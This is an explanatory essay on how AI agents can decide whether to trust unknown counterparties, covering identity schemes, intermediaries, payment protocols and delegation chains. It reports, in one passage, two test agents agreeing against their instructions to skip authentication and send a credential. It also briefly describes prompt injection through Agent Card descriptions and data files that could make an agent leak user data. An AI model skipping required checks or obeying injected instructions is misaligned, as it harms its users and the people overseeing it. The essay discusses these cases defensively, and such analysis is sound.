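# How AI agents can deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet

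## What it means to deal with an unknown agent

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as buying goods, making bookings or fetching data. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The counterparty is whoever or whatever the agent deals with in a task, which may be a person, a website or another agent. If neither the agent nor its principal has dealt with a counterparty before, the agent needs a basis for deciding whether to proceed. Four approaches have serious advocates. The agent can demand a verifiable public identity. It can rely on a known intermediary that vouches for the counterparty. It can consult an open record of ratings, backed by deposits that counterparties forfeit if they cheat. Or it can check the transaction itself, without judging the counterparty's character.

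The problem of deciding whether to trust an unknown agent is older than language models. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a comparison of recent agent protocols, traces attempts to formalise it to the 1990s, particularly to Marsh's 1994 framework, which represented trust as a quantity that a program revises with experience and context. Three decades of work on reputation scores and trust networks followed, but Hu and Rong consider trust in open networks of agents still far from solved.

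### Open and closed environments

An agent has little reason to question a request from another agent inside the same company, because the same management deployed both, can read both logs, and can switch either one off. On a commercial platform, buyers and sellers may be strangers, but both hold accounts with the operator, which decides who enters, records what happens, and can refund a buyer or expel a seller. An open agent environment has no such operator. Anyone's agent can enter, and nobody can admit, monitor and sanction all the parties.

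*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes systems that work within an organisation from those that work between organisations. It expects systems between organisations to be harder to get adopted, because different parties may choose incompatible protocols. It also explains why training agents better is not enough, since training shapes only the agent that receives it. A buyer has no control over how a stranger trained its agent and usually cannot find out, so any assurance has to come from something outside the agent.

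The open case will plausibly be the common one, though this is a forecast. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper led from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how porous their boundaries are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to an economy that nobody designed, with very porous boundaries that no single actor could close alone. Porousness is not quite the same as openness, since a tightly run marketplace can still cause trouble outside itself, but an economy that emerges without a designer is unlikely to have one gatekeeper.

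### Four questions about a stranger

"Can I trust this agent?" bundles together several questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

- Who is it? A modest answer is that it is the same party as last time. A fuller one names a registered company or a person.
- For whom does it act, and with what authority? AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so somebody else has to answer for what they do. Their term "identity binding" covers two steps: authenticating a person or company, and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public; a trusted party could hold it and release it only for legal action. Authority is a further matter, since a principal permits its agent some acts and not others. A seller has the same worry about a buyer's agent: did anyone allow it to spend this money?
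- Will it perform? Hu and Rong split this into competence and willingness. A seller's agent whose model fabricates figures may ship a useless file without anyone intending fraud, and the buyer is just as badly off.
- What can the injured party do if it does not perform? This is recourse: reclaiming the money, undoing the action, going to arbitration, suing.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* divides the subject in much the same way, into identity and attribution, reliability, and the law of delegated authority. Recourse falls under the third, but authority and recourse are better treated separately, because an agent with full authority to sell may still sell bad goods, and a buyer who knows exactly whom to sue may find that suing costs more than the loss.

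Chan and colleagues suggest that counterparties may deal more readily with an agent bound to a legal identity because recourse is easier after a failure. Whether identified agents also fail less often is a separate, empirical question.

### Being able to talk and pay

Trust and coordination are easy to confuse. Trust, in the sense that matters for the four questions, is a reason to expect that a counterparty will deliver. Coordination is a set of shared conventions for finding one another, exchanging messages and moving money. Most of what engineers have built for agents since 2024 is coordination. It is useful and probably indispensable, but it gives an agent little reason to expect that a stranger will deliver.

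Much of dealing with an unknown agent depends on public-key signatures. A party generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, a string that only the holder of that key could have made for that exact message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain key signed a certain text, but not who holds the key or whether the text is true. To connect a key with a name, someone else has to sign a statement linking the two. Web browsers recognise sites this way, using a certificate authority's signed statement that a key belongs to a domain. Keys are easy to generate, so one party can hold thousands. This makes possible what Chan and colleagues,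 like others in the field, call a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain undue influence.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a two-part developer guide (Ghumare, 2026). The client agent fetches a file called the Agent Card from a fixed location on the other agent's domain, picks an address from it and sends a message there. If the work takes time, the client gets back a task with a number and a status, and later the output. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client never sees its model, memory, tools or plan.

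The client therefore relies heavily on the Agent Card, which contains the agent's name, description, provider, skills and address, and the credentials a caller needs. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares it to a business card, which is fair because the agent's owner writes it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing optional. To sign a card, the owner puts it into a standard form (fixed order of fields, no stray spaces), signs the result, and attaches the signature with a label for the key. The client rebuilds the same standard form, obtains the public key and checks the signature. It may take the key from a store of providers it already trusts, or from an address that came with the signature. If it relies only on that address, the check shows only that the card matches a key the signer chose.

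Checking is still worthwhile. The second part of Ghumare's guide describes two attacks that security researchers at Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. Checking the signature against the right key stops this. In the other, the descriptions inside a card contain instructions aimed at the language model that reads them. A signature doesn't help if the attacker owns the card. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether the organisation behind the key should get the work. A2A has no standard registry to help with that decision.

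The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data and does not involve handing a task to another agent. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A server offers functions, such as a database search, that the application running the model can call. According to the MCP specification, developers should treat a tool's description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. This advice is sound, but it is circular for an agent facing a server it has never met, because the agent still needs to find out whether to trust the server.

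Payment has its own convention, x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created and named after "402 Payment Required", a status code in HTTP, the protocol of the web. When a buyer requests something from a server, the server returns code 402 and payment instructions. The buyer's software signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment itself or, as Coinbase recommends in its documentation, through a "facilitator", a service that verifies and settles payments. The buyer needs no account, session or access key, as Cloudflare's *x402* explains, so two strangers can trade in seconds. Coinbase contributed x402 to the Linux Foundation (2026) in April. By July the new x402 Foundation had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. The Linux Foundation intends the protocol to support card payments as well as stablecoins, which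 are cryptocurrencies pegged to ordinary money.

Whether payment or delivery comes first affects which side has to trust the other. According to the x402 project's summary, the server verifies and settles the payment before it provides the resource. The seller is therefore paid before it delivers anything, while the buyer pays for something it has not seen. The buyer's risk depends on the means of payment, which x402 leaves flexible, according to Circle, a stablecoin issuer. Card networks have procedures for disputes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency transfers are typically irreversible and can be made without identification, so a buyer who pays that way and receives an empty file may have lost the whole sum to a seller it cannot identify.

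### A $20 purchase

Suppose an agent's user needs a data file that is worth $25 to her, and a seller the agent has never encountered offers it for $20. If the seller is honest, meaning that it delivers the file as described, she gains G = $5. If not, the file is worthless, the payment is gone, and she loses L = $20. Write p for the probability that the seller is honest. The purchase has an expected value of

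pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when

p > L / (G + L) = 20 / 25 = 0.8.

At p = 0.7 the agent loses $2.50 on average by buying, even though the seller is probably honest. At p = 0.9 it gains $2.50 on average.

Because the buyer could lose the whole price, the threshold is the price divided by the value, so it is high when the margin is thin. A two-cent file worth two and a half cents has the same threshold of 0.8, although a mistake there costs less. At a price of $5, the agent could buy at any p above 0.2, but a seller with no file to deliver can afford to charge little, so a low price may itself lower p.

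The threshold probability of 0.8 is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. An agent that starts with no idea either way, at 1 to 1, therefore needs evidence that is at least four times as likely to come from an honest seller as from a dishonest one. A signed Agent Card falls well short of that, because a dishonest seller can write and sign one as easily as an honest seller can, and evidence that both produce equally often doesn't change the odds.

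Every proposal for dealing with strangers raises p, lowers L, or does both. Ratings and credentials work mainly on p. Refunding $15 of the $20 when the file is bad cuts L to 5 and the threshold to 0.5, without making the seller any more honest. A deposit can do both if the risk of losing it deters cheating and the buyer receives the money. Safeguards also cost money. A check that costs $1 on every purchase raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.84 before counting its benefits, and one that costs $5 wipes out the gain.

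This calculation leaves out what the buyer learns about the seller, which may make a poor first bet worth accepting if the buyer expects to return. The loss can also exceed the price. If the file contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to leak its user's data, and the damage comes to $200, the threshold rises to about 0.98. The formula gives the threshold, but nothing in A2A, MCP or x402 supplies an estimate of p, so the agent has to find its own grounds for one.

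### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong sort the possible reasons into six kinds. They call the first one "Brief"; "credential" is the plainer word.

| Basis | What the buyer relies on | Main weakness, per Hu and Rong | Views that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | A signed statement, usually from a third party | Only as good as the issuer; may outlast good behaviour | Public identity; intermediaries |
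| Claim | The seller's own description, such as an Agent Card | Nobody has verified it | None alone; all use it to find candidates |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | Costly; the task must be checkable | Checking the transaction |
| Stake | A deposit the seller forfeits for misconduct | Someone must detect and judge the misconduct | Open reputation and deposits |
| Reputation | Ratings and past dealings | Sybil attacks, collusion, no record for newcomers | Open reputation and deposits; intermediaries, in private form |
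| Constraint | Limits on what the other side can do | Limits can fail, and they reduce usefulness | Checking the transaction; intermediaries |

Hu and Rong were classifying protocols, so their categories match the four views only loosely. Advocates of public identity build on credentials and on standards such as Web Bot Auth, by which agents sign their web requests, and the Agent Name Service, which ties an agent to an internet domain name. Those who favour intermediaries also use credentials, but rely heavily on the vouching party's own records and controls. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, supports open reputation with public registries for agents' identities, ratings and checks of their work. Checking the transaction relies on proof and constraint, and a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, takes this approach.

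Hu and Rong argue that A2A relies mainly on claim and constraint, which suits companies that already know who will take part but works poorly in open, hostile settings. They conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They compare designs and report no experiments, so they can argue about how each mechanism could fail but not about how often it does. Their argument is fairly convincing because the weaknesses in the table differ enough for one mechanism to compensate for another's.

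Hu and Rong propose asking for more evidence as the possible harm grows. Claims and credentials would be enough for read-only queries. Small payments would need signed authorisation, receipts and perhaps a small refundable bond, and high-stakes actions would need proofs and substantial deposits. This scheme fits the $20 file less well, because the lighter rules for small payments rely on those payments being reversible, and a stablecoin payment to a stranger may be final.

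## The case for giving every agent a verifiable public identity

People get into strangers' cars partly because the car has a licence plate and the ride company has checked who the driver is. Chan and colleagues use both comparisons for AI agents, and together these explain most of the appeal of public identity. Its advocates argue that a person or company that others can find, and that has something to lose, will usually control its agents, and that an injured party can hold it responsible when it does not. They do not claim that identifying an agent shows it to be good.

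If nobody can trace the seller of the $20 data file, a dishonest seller keeps the money. Suppose an identified seller loses $2,000 whenever a cheated buyer pursues it successfully, whether through a court, a cancelled domain name or lost customers. Cheating then loses money if more than one in a hundred cheated buyers succeeds. Identity doesn't guarantee a court to hear the case or a buyer determined to pursue it, and few people will sue over $20, but without identity the chance of success is close to zero.

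### What training leaves out

Developers can train an agent to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but they do not know how to make it reliably resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues conclude that a company may want further assurance before relying on agents for valuable work. They compare training an agent to driving lessons, which improve drivers but do not remove the need for traffic lights and speed limits.

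There is also a simpler reason, which is that the seller's principal may want to cheat. An agent is aligned, in the usual narrow sense, if it does what its principal wants, so even a perfectly aligned agent would then help defraud the buyer.

Chan and colleagues propose attaching information to agents through identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links them to the agent, so there is someone to take legal action against. For example, scams would be easier to trace if people who received an agent's phone calls could see who controls it. The link could also help prove that an agent entered into a contract for a particular principal. It is useful even when responsibility is shared between the employee who runs the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. Identity binding also makes it harder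 for one person to create many false identities. Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through many fake accounts.

Certification adds claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive data afterwards. A counterparty has to verify the claim and check that the certificate belongs to the agent it is talking to. Chan and colleagues say that how to do the second check is an open question. They want certificates to cover only what current science can establish, which probably excludes any useful guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule. Certifiers can also fail, as TRUSTe did when it certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks.

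An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent, meaning a model plus its memory, tools and history for a particular user. The ID would link to the instance's certificates and to the identity behind it. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, IDs could connect their activities to the agent that created them. A service could also suspend one misbehaving instance without affecting the others. Existing identifiers don't do this well, because login tokens work at only one service, while network addresses change and several users may share one. Chan and colleagues present these ideas as a research agenda and did not test them.

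### Cerf's argument and the design he advises on

Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's TCP/IP protocol, began supporting verifiable identities for agents in July 2026. Just after leaving Google, he joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-name company Identity Digital. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes the problem the project is meant to solve. Companies want their agents to deal directly with other agents on the open web, but the web has no common way to establish who owns an agent or who is responsible for its actions.

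Cerf gave a fuller reason in an interview that InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026) summarised in October. He argued that parents can discipline a child by taking away a phone, but no such incentive or punishment works on an AI system. Software therefore cannot take the blame, and the defendant must always be a person or a company. Cerf also wants audit trails that courts would accept as evidence. He wants common standards for agents from different developers because agents that negotiate in ordinary language may misunderstand each other and lose money.

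This is a good argument for having an accountable party behind every agent, but a weaker one for making that party publicly identifiable, because an intermediary that knows who the party is and can pursue it would also satisfy Cerf's condition.

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes Identity Digital's design, which uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory in which computers look up domain names. Registration agreements and established dispute procedures already cover everyone who registers a domain, so Ihsanullah sees no need for a new naming authority. Each agent gets either its own domain or a name under its owner's domain. Under that name, the owner publishes a short DNS record containing the accountable party's domain and signature, links to two sets of public keys and a status service, and a reference to a log of the agent's history.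 Another agent can then verify the identity as follows.

1. It looks up the record, and rejects it if anything required is missing or if there is more than one.
2. It fetches the accountable party's public key over a secure connection and checks the signature on the record.
3. It connects to the agent and checks that the agent's web certificate is valid for its name.
4. It retrieves the log entry that created the identity. Both the accountable party and the agent must have signed this entry, each with its own key. A company therefore cannot claim someone else's agent, and a fraudster's agent cannot claim to belong to a reputable company.
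5. It asks the status service whether the identity is still active, and does not proceed without a fresh answer.

For high-stakes operations, the verifier also checks the log for proof that nobody has revoked the identity. The log makes the identity durable. Ihsanullah gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor may need to know who was responsible for it and which key was valid at the time. The log would still show this, while DNS holds only current records. An owner can drop an identity and start again, but verifiers can see that the new one has no history.

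Ihsanullah states that DNSid's scope does not include whether the accountable party is honest. Finding out who that party is may also take a request to a registrar or a legal process, because the design lets agents operate under pseudonyms. Advocates count this pseudonymity as an answer to privacy objections. Domains are cheap, and a fraudster can try to register one with false details. The buyer therefore gets a lead that a court could follow, and its quality depends on the registrar.

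Some of the strongest advocates also sell domain names. Ihsanullah writes that DNSid's benefits are greatest when each agent has its own domain. That may well be right, but a company that runs domain registries would also benefit greatly from this arrangement.

### Web Bot Auth

A bot normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth replaces that text with a signature, using HTTP Message Signatures, an existing internet standard for signing web requests.

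An agent's operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain. When the agent sends a request, its software writes a short text that includes the name of the website it is contacting, the time, an expiry time, a label for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. It signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, usually with a pointer to the operator's key file. The website fetches the public key or uses a stored copy, rebuilds the same text from the request, and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.

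The signed text names the website, so a site that receives a signed request cannot pass it off as its own at another site. The expiry time limits how long anyone can reuse the request at the same site, and a site that wants more protection can require each request to include a random number that it accepts only once.

A successful check shows that the request came from software holding that operator's key, but not which user the agent is working for or what the user allowed. The check also identifies only the buyer's agent, so the buyer learns nothing about the seller beyond what an ordinary web certificate shows.

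### The Agent Name Service

ANS is for finding agents as well as verifying them. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues that the internet already has the blueprint for it. He is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, a domain registrar that contributed to ANS, so he too has a commercial interest.

In the design GoDaddy's engineers have described, an agent's name combines a domain name with a version number. The operator applies to a registration authority, which checks that the applicant controls the domain, typically by asking it to publish a random value there. The authority then arranges a certificate for that agent and version, and adds the registration to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A client that knows the agent's name looks it up in DNS to find the agent's address and description. It connects, checks that the certificate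 matches the name, and can consult the log to confirm the registration. A client that knows only what kind of agent it needs must first query a search service that indexes registered agents.

The domain name therefore ties the agent to whoever controls the domain, and the authority mainly verifies that control. Digital Identity NZ's *Why AI agents need trusted identity infrastructure* (2026) welcomes ANS partly because it could link agents' identities to organisations' identities and to verifiable credentials. Users could then check whom an agent represents and whether it has the right authority. This link is still only a possibility, and a domain name alone does not provide it. Digital Identity NZ also argues that the infrastructure should be neutral, since a few companies with proprietary systems could lock users in and would be hard to hold to account.

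### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) can work without a domain name. Its holder generates a key pair, creates the identifier, and publishes a document with the public key, often on a distributed ledger, which is a record that several organisations maintain together. The document doesn't include who the holder is. Other parties provide that information in verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder.

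Suppose a business registry wants to certify that a seller's agent belongs to a registered company. It signs a statement linking the agent's DID to the company and gives this credential to the agent, which stores it in a digital wallet. When a buyer asks for evidence, the agent puts the credential into a "presentation", typically adds a random number that the buyer has just sent, and signs the result. The buyer's software looks up the public keys of the agent and the registry to check their signatures. The agent's signature shows that it holds the DID's private key now and is not replaying an old message. The registry's signature shows that nobody has changed the statement. The registry takes no part in this exchange and need not learn who the agent deals with.

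Issuers need a separate mechanism to withdraw a credential, because the signature on it remains mathematically valid. The World Wide Web Consortium, which standardised DIDs and verifiable credentials, has a method that uses a status list, a long string of ones and zeros published by the issuer. Each credential includes its own position in the string. The verifier downloads the whole string and checks whether the bit at that position is 1, which means the credential has been withdrawn. The string has well over 100,000 positions, so the download does not reveal which credential the verifier wanted to check.

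The buyer still has to decide whether to trust the registry, and the cryptography does not help with that. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how to identify and appoint trustworthy issuers. It suggests that the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and companies, could be adapted to agents.

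They also built a working prototype with two organisations of two agents each. In each organisation, one agent issued credentials to the other. The two recipients then contacted each other through A2A and exchanged their credentials, using a public test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. Ordinary software tools did the signing and checking, while the language models followed a description of the procedure in their instructions and decided what to send, when to call a tool and when to go on to the next step. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues ran the procedure within each organisation 100 times per model and the exchange between organisations 10 times per model, using OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

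The cryptography worked, but the models were unreliable at running it. With GPT-4.1, the exchange between organisations and the procedure within one of them succeeded nearly every time. The procedure within the other organisation often failed, although its instructions were almost the same and only the software framework was different. Agents forgot data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for more. In several cases a model changed a credential while passing it on, for instance by misspelling a field, so the signature no longer matched. Waiting for the models to respond also took up almost all of the procedures' running time.

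Most of these failures were harmless because they ended without a credential or a connection. In the one exception, an agent failed to authenticate itself, the two agents agreed, against their instructions, that checking one side was enough, and a credential was sent. This happened once in more than 800 runs, but nobody was attacking the system, and an attacker would try to bring about this kind of agreement. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer spelling mistakes. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan a better remedy, in which ordinary code handles the fixed steps and the model decides when to start a dialogue, what to share and how to interpret the claims it receives.

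### Checking a chain of authority

Knowing who is behind the buyer's agent does not show whether the agent has authority to place the order. The agent may also be several steps away from the person who granted that authority.

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* covers a webinar of 11 November 2026 in which Marie Eichholtzer, a senior digital specialist at the World Bank, listed what a grant of authority should contain. It should record the principal, the person making the grant, the party that will act, the permitted acts and their limits, whether that party acts alone or jointly with others, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the party may pass the authority on.

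Suppose a user signs a grant that lets her assistant agent spend up to $100 on data until Friday and delegate this authority once. The assistant signs a further grant that lets a purchasing agent spend up to $25 on one file. The purchasing agent then orders the $20 file and sends both grants with the order. The seller's software has to check that:

- the user whose money is at stake signed the original grant;
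- the assistant named in her grant signed the purchasing agent's grant, and she allowed it to delegate;
- neither grant has expired or been withdrawn;
- the agent placing the order holds the key named in its grant;
- the order falls within both grants.

In general, if Aᵢ is the set of acts that grant i permits, the agent at the end of a chain of n grants may do only what all of them permit:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

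No link can add authority. If the assistant had written $500 into the purchasing agent's grant, the user's limit of $100 would still apply.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce. If the $100 covers all purchases together, two sellers can each receive an order for $60, find it within the limit, and accept it. Every signature is valid, but neither seller can see the other's order. To prevent this, someone has to keep a live record of what the agent has spent.

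Eichholtzer described three ways for a service to check authority. It can keep its own record of the grant. It can query an official source, as Finnish services do when they use Suomi.fi to check in real time whether one person may act for another. Or it can accept a portable signed document such as a verifiable credential, which she compared to a sealed letter of authority. The document works without a network connection, but a seller that reads it offline cannot know what the agent has spent elsewhere or whether the user has since withdrawn the grant. For small, frequent purchases, a document that expires quickly is probably good enough, but larger ones justify a live query.

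Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure answers the questions a government service must ask before it lets an agent act.

| What the service needs to establish | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does the agent's authority cover this specific action? | Still to be built |

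The "strong" rating assumes a national ID system. Proof that someone may represent a company often rests on administrative records alone, though GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, is developing verifiable versions of them that address this problem. These are one specialist's judgements about public services, and private sellers on the open internet are probably worse off because they may have no access to a national ID system. The judgements suggest that identity infrastructure is weakest at showing whether whoever places an order may represent the company, which is what matters most to the seller.

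Despite this, the World Bank urges governments to decide now who issues and revokes agents' authority, and to pilot one transaction from the granting of that authority to its withdrawal. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has set up a group to prepare standards for agents' identity and authority, but the group cannot issue binding standards.

### Stolen keys, stale records and changed models

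A thief who copies an agent's private key can impersonate the agent perfectly. Ihsanullah therefore proposes two keys. The agent signs its daily work with an operational key, while the accountable party keeps a separate key for signing the DNS record and revoking the identity. Someone who steals the operational key can pose as the agent but cannot change the DNS record or stop the accountable party from revoking the identity. However, the accountable party must then start again without the agent's history, because DNSid does not yet have a way to replace a stolen key and keep that history. It also has no procedure for recovering the accountable party's own key if that is lost or stolen.

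Revocation also takes time. Computers store copies of DNS records, so a revoked identity can look valid until those copies expire. DNSid therefore requires a query to the status service before a new interaction. Ihsanullah acknowledges that revocation takes effect only shortly after the owner has detected the problem and the news has spread. Detection may well be the slower step, and faster status checks don't speed it up. Eichholtzer recommends that agents never use a citizen's login and instead have their own credentials with a time limit. The time limit at least makes a stolen credential useless after a while.

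One identifier can cover many running copies. A Web Bot Auth key can sign for an operator's entire fleet. When a platform hosts agents for its users, DNSid treats the platform as the accountable party and relies on the platform's internal records to connect an act with a user. This is enough to hold someone responsible for damage. But a seller that has had trouble with one agent out of a million under the same name must either block them all or keep dealing with the one that caused the trouble. IDs for individual instances would solve this only if operators issue them and counterparties insist on seeing them.

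The hardest case is when a company replaces the model that runs its agent but keeps the same domain, keys and history. DNSid's core log entries cover the creation of an identity, changes of operational key, revocation, retirement and moves between logs, and a new model need not trigger any of them. Ihsanullah deliberately leaves the monitoring of agents' behaviour to other systems. ANS includes a version number in the name, which helps if the operator updates it whenever the agent changes. Chan and colleagues accept that certificates can become outdated and leave open when an issuer should revoke them. The change of model doesn't matter to a buyer who wants someone to hold liable, since the same company is still responsible for the agent. But it matters to a buyer who relied on the name because the agent did good work last month, since a different model did that work.

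## The case for letting known intermediaries vouch

A hotel accepts a card from a guest it has never seen, without investigating them, because a bank knows the guest and a card network has settled in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Advocates of vouching want AI agents to rely in the same way on companies that already know the parties, such as network operators, card networks, identity firms and arbitration bodies. This would also meet Cerf's demand for an accountable party behind every agent.

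Intermediaries save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 companies run shopping agents and 100,000 shops sell to them. If every company vets every shop and vice versa, they make 200 million judgements, whereas a single intermediary that vets everybody makes 101,000.

An intermediary can also spot fraud that a single shop would miss. A thief who places one bad order at each of 500 shops looks like an ordinary new customer to each one, but a network that carries all 500 orders can detect the pattern. For example, PayPal proposes to feed agents' purchase data into fraud models trained on transactions worldwide. A large payment company can also cover a loss, which a public record of the seller's name cannot do, but most current proposals offer checks and evidence rather than compensation.

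### Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, so it deals with both the sites and the agents that visit them. In November 2026 it joined Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID "proof of human" credential, in proposing a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), by Bryan Becker, a product director there, is the framework's founding text. It mainly concerns agents, such as Meta's Muse, that run on an operator's computers rather than the user's.

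Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the store cannot prove which of the four authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through her, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three as well. Neither business has a complaint about Ezra herself. A website has the same problem with an agent that serves thousands of people.

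Cloudflare's answer starts from its Intermediation Principle, under which users and sites should keep the relationship and the security responsibilities they would have had without an intermediary (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Sites could once block intermediaries such as VPNs, which hide a user's network address, and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most visitors arrive through agents. It gives no figure for agents' share of traffic today. Becker cites 51% for bots of every kind and expects 99% "pretty quickly", though that is a personal guess.

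The framework lets a site ask for more identification as the risk rises. The table applies the four tiers to the client who guesses passwords.

| Tier | What the site can recognise | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent only | Accept or ban Ezra along with all four clients |
| Session | One session with one running copy of the agent | End that session, though the client can start another |
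| Account | The same user across sessions, through an identifier from the operator or a third party | Block that client until he gets a new account |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, through a government ID or a credential such as World ID | Block that person even if he changes accounts or agents |

The higher tiers make it harder to escape a ban, but they also make it easier for sites to combine their records on a person. The account tier is probably enough for most purchases. Walmart has announced a similar system. According to Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, each agent will get its own profile inside the customer's account, and the customer will either approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50.

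A stable identifier lets a site build a history for each customer. A loyal customer then keeps her reputation even when her agent's traffic looks automated, and someone who keeps changing identities stands out because he never has a history. The framework also makes operators responsible for their users. When a site reports an abusive user, the operator must act, much as email providers act on spam reports, and in return the site doesn't block the operator's other users. Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators do this before it gives them verified status, so it would be vouching for operators who in turn vouch for their users.

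Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. At that rate, it would receive more than three times as many applications in a year as it now has entries, though Cloudflare need not accept them all. To be verified, an agent must identify itself securely, behave as it claims and commit no abuse. Cloudflare advises most sites to let verified bots and agents in, so a listing is valuable. People can review 50 applications a week, but the number may grow too large for that if anyone can launch an agent.

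Part of this already works. Some Cloudflare customers can block one user of a personal agent without blocking the agent itself, through a "hashed" user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the user's account. The rest is a proposal with no timetable. A coalition is supposed to take well-defined problems to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core standards, but Rijo points out that the coalition's members are unnamed. The framework protects websites from the people behind agents, but does little to help an agent check whether a website will deliver what it promises.

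### One purchase, from mandate to dispute

Payment companies have worked out purchases in much more detail. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), signed documents called mandates replace the assumption that a human clicked "buy". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code, rather than a language model, to do all the checking. That is sensible, because the models in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype often garbled credentials while passing them on.

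Suppose the user wants the $20 data file but will be away when her agent finds it.

1. Her agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. They might allow one file of a certain description, for at most $25, until Friday. Both include the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that ordinary code controls, shows her these limits, and she signs them.
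3. The agent finds the seller, whose software sends back a signed checkout listing the file and its price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Each is tied to the checkout by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The agent signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds her payment details compares the payment mandates with her limits and releases a payment credential.
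6. The seller receives this credential and the checkout mandates. Its software verifies the signatures, compares the hash with the checkout it issued, and tests the order against her limits.
7. The seller's payment processor confirms that the credential covers this checkout and takes the money. Signed receipts record the result.

The company in step 5 could also solve the problem of the agent that places two $60 orders on a $100 limit. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing the previous attempt was rejected, but a faulty agent might ignore this. The company releases the payments, so it can see both orders and keep a running total.

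The mandates' usefulness in a dispute depends on what the parties disagree about. If the user claims she never ordered the file, the seller can produce the checkout mandate and receipt, and the payment companies can produce theirs. Whoever judges the dispute can recompute the hashes to confirm that all the documents concern the same checkout. The user will then find it hard to deny the order.

If the file turns out to be empty, the same documents prove what the seller promised, but someone still has to open the file to confirm that it's empty. If the agent bought the wrong file within the user's limits, every signature will still be valid. Dominic Forrest of iProov raised a similar problem at an industry conference, saying that an agent can hold a valid login without anyone having verified what its user intended (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). His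 company sells face checks for confirming approval. These would help if the user looked at the actual order, but she would have to be present to approve it.

AP2 does not decide who bears the loss when a purchase is disputed. Version 0.2 leaves dispute resolution out of its scope, and version 0.1 expected merchants to submit mandates as evidence under the card networks' rules. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer who spoke at the same conference as Forrest, said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A user who pays in stablecoins may therefore have nobody to refund her, even if AP2 gives her good evidence.

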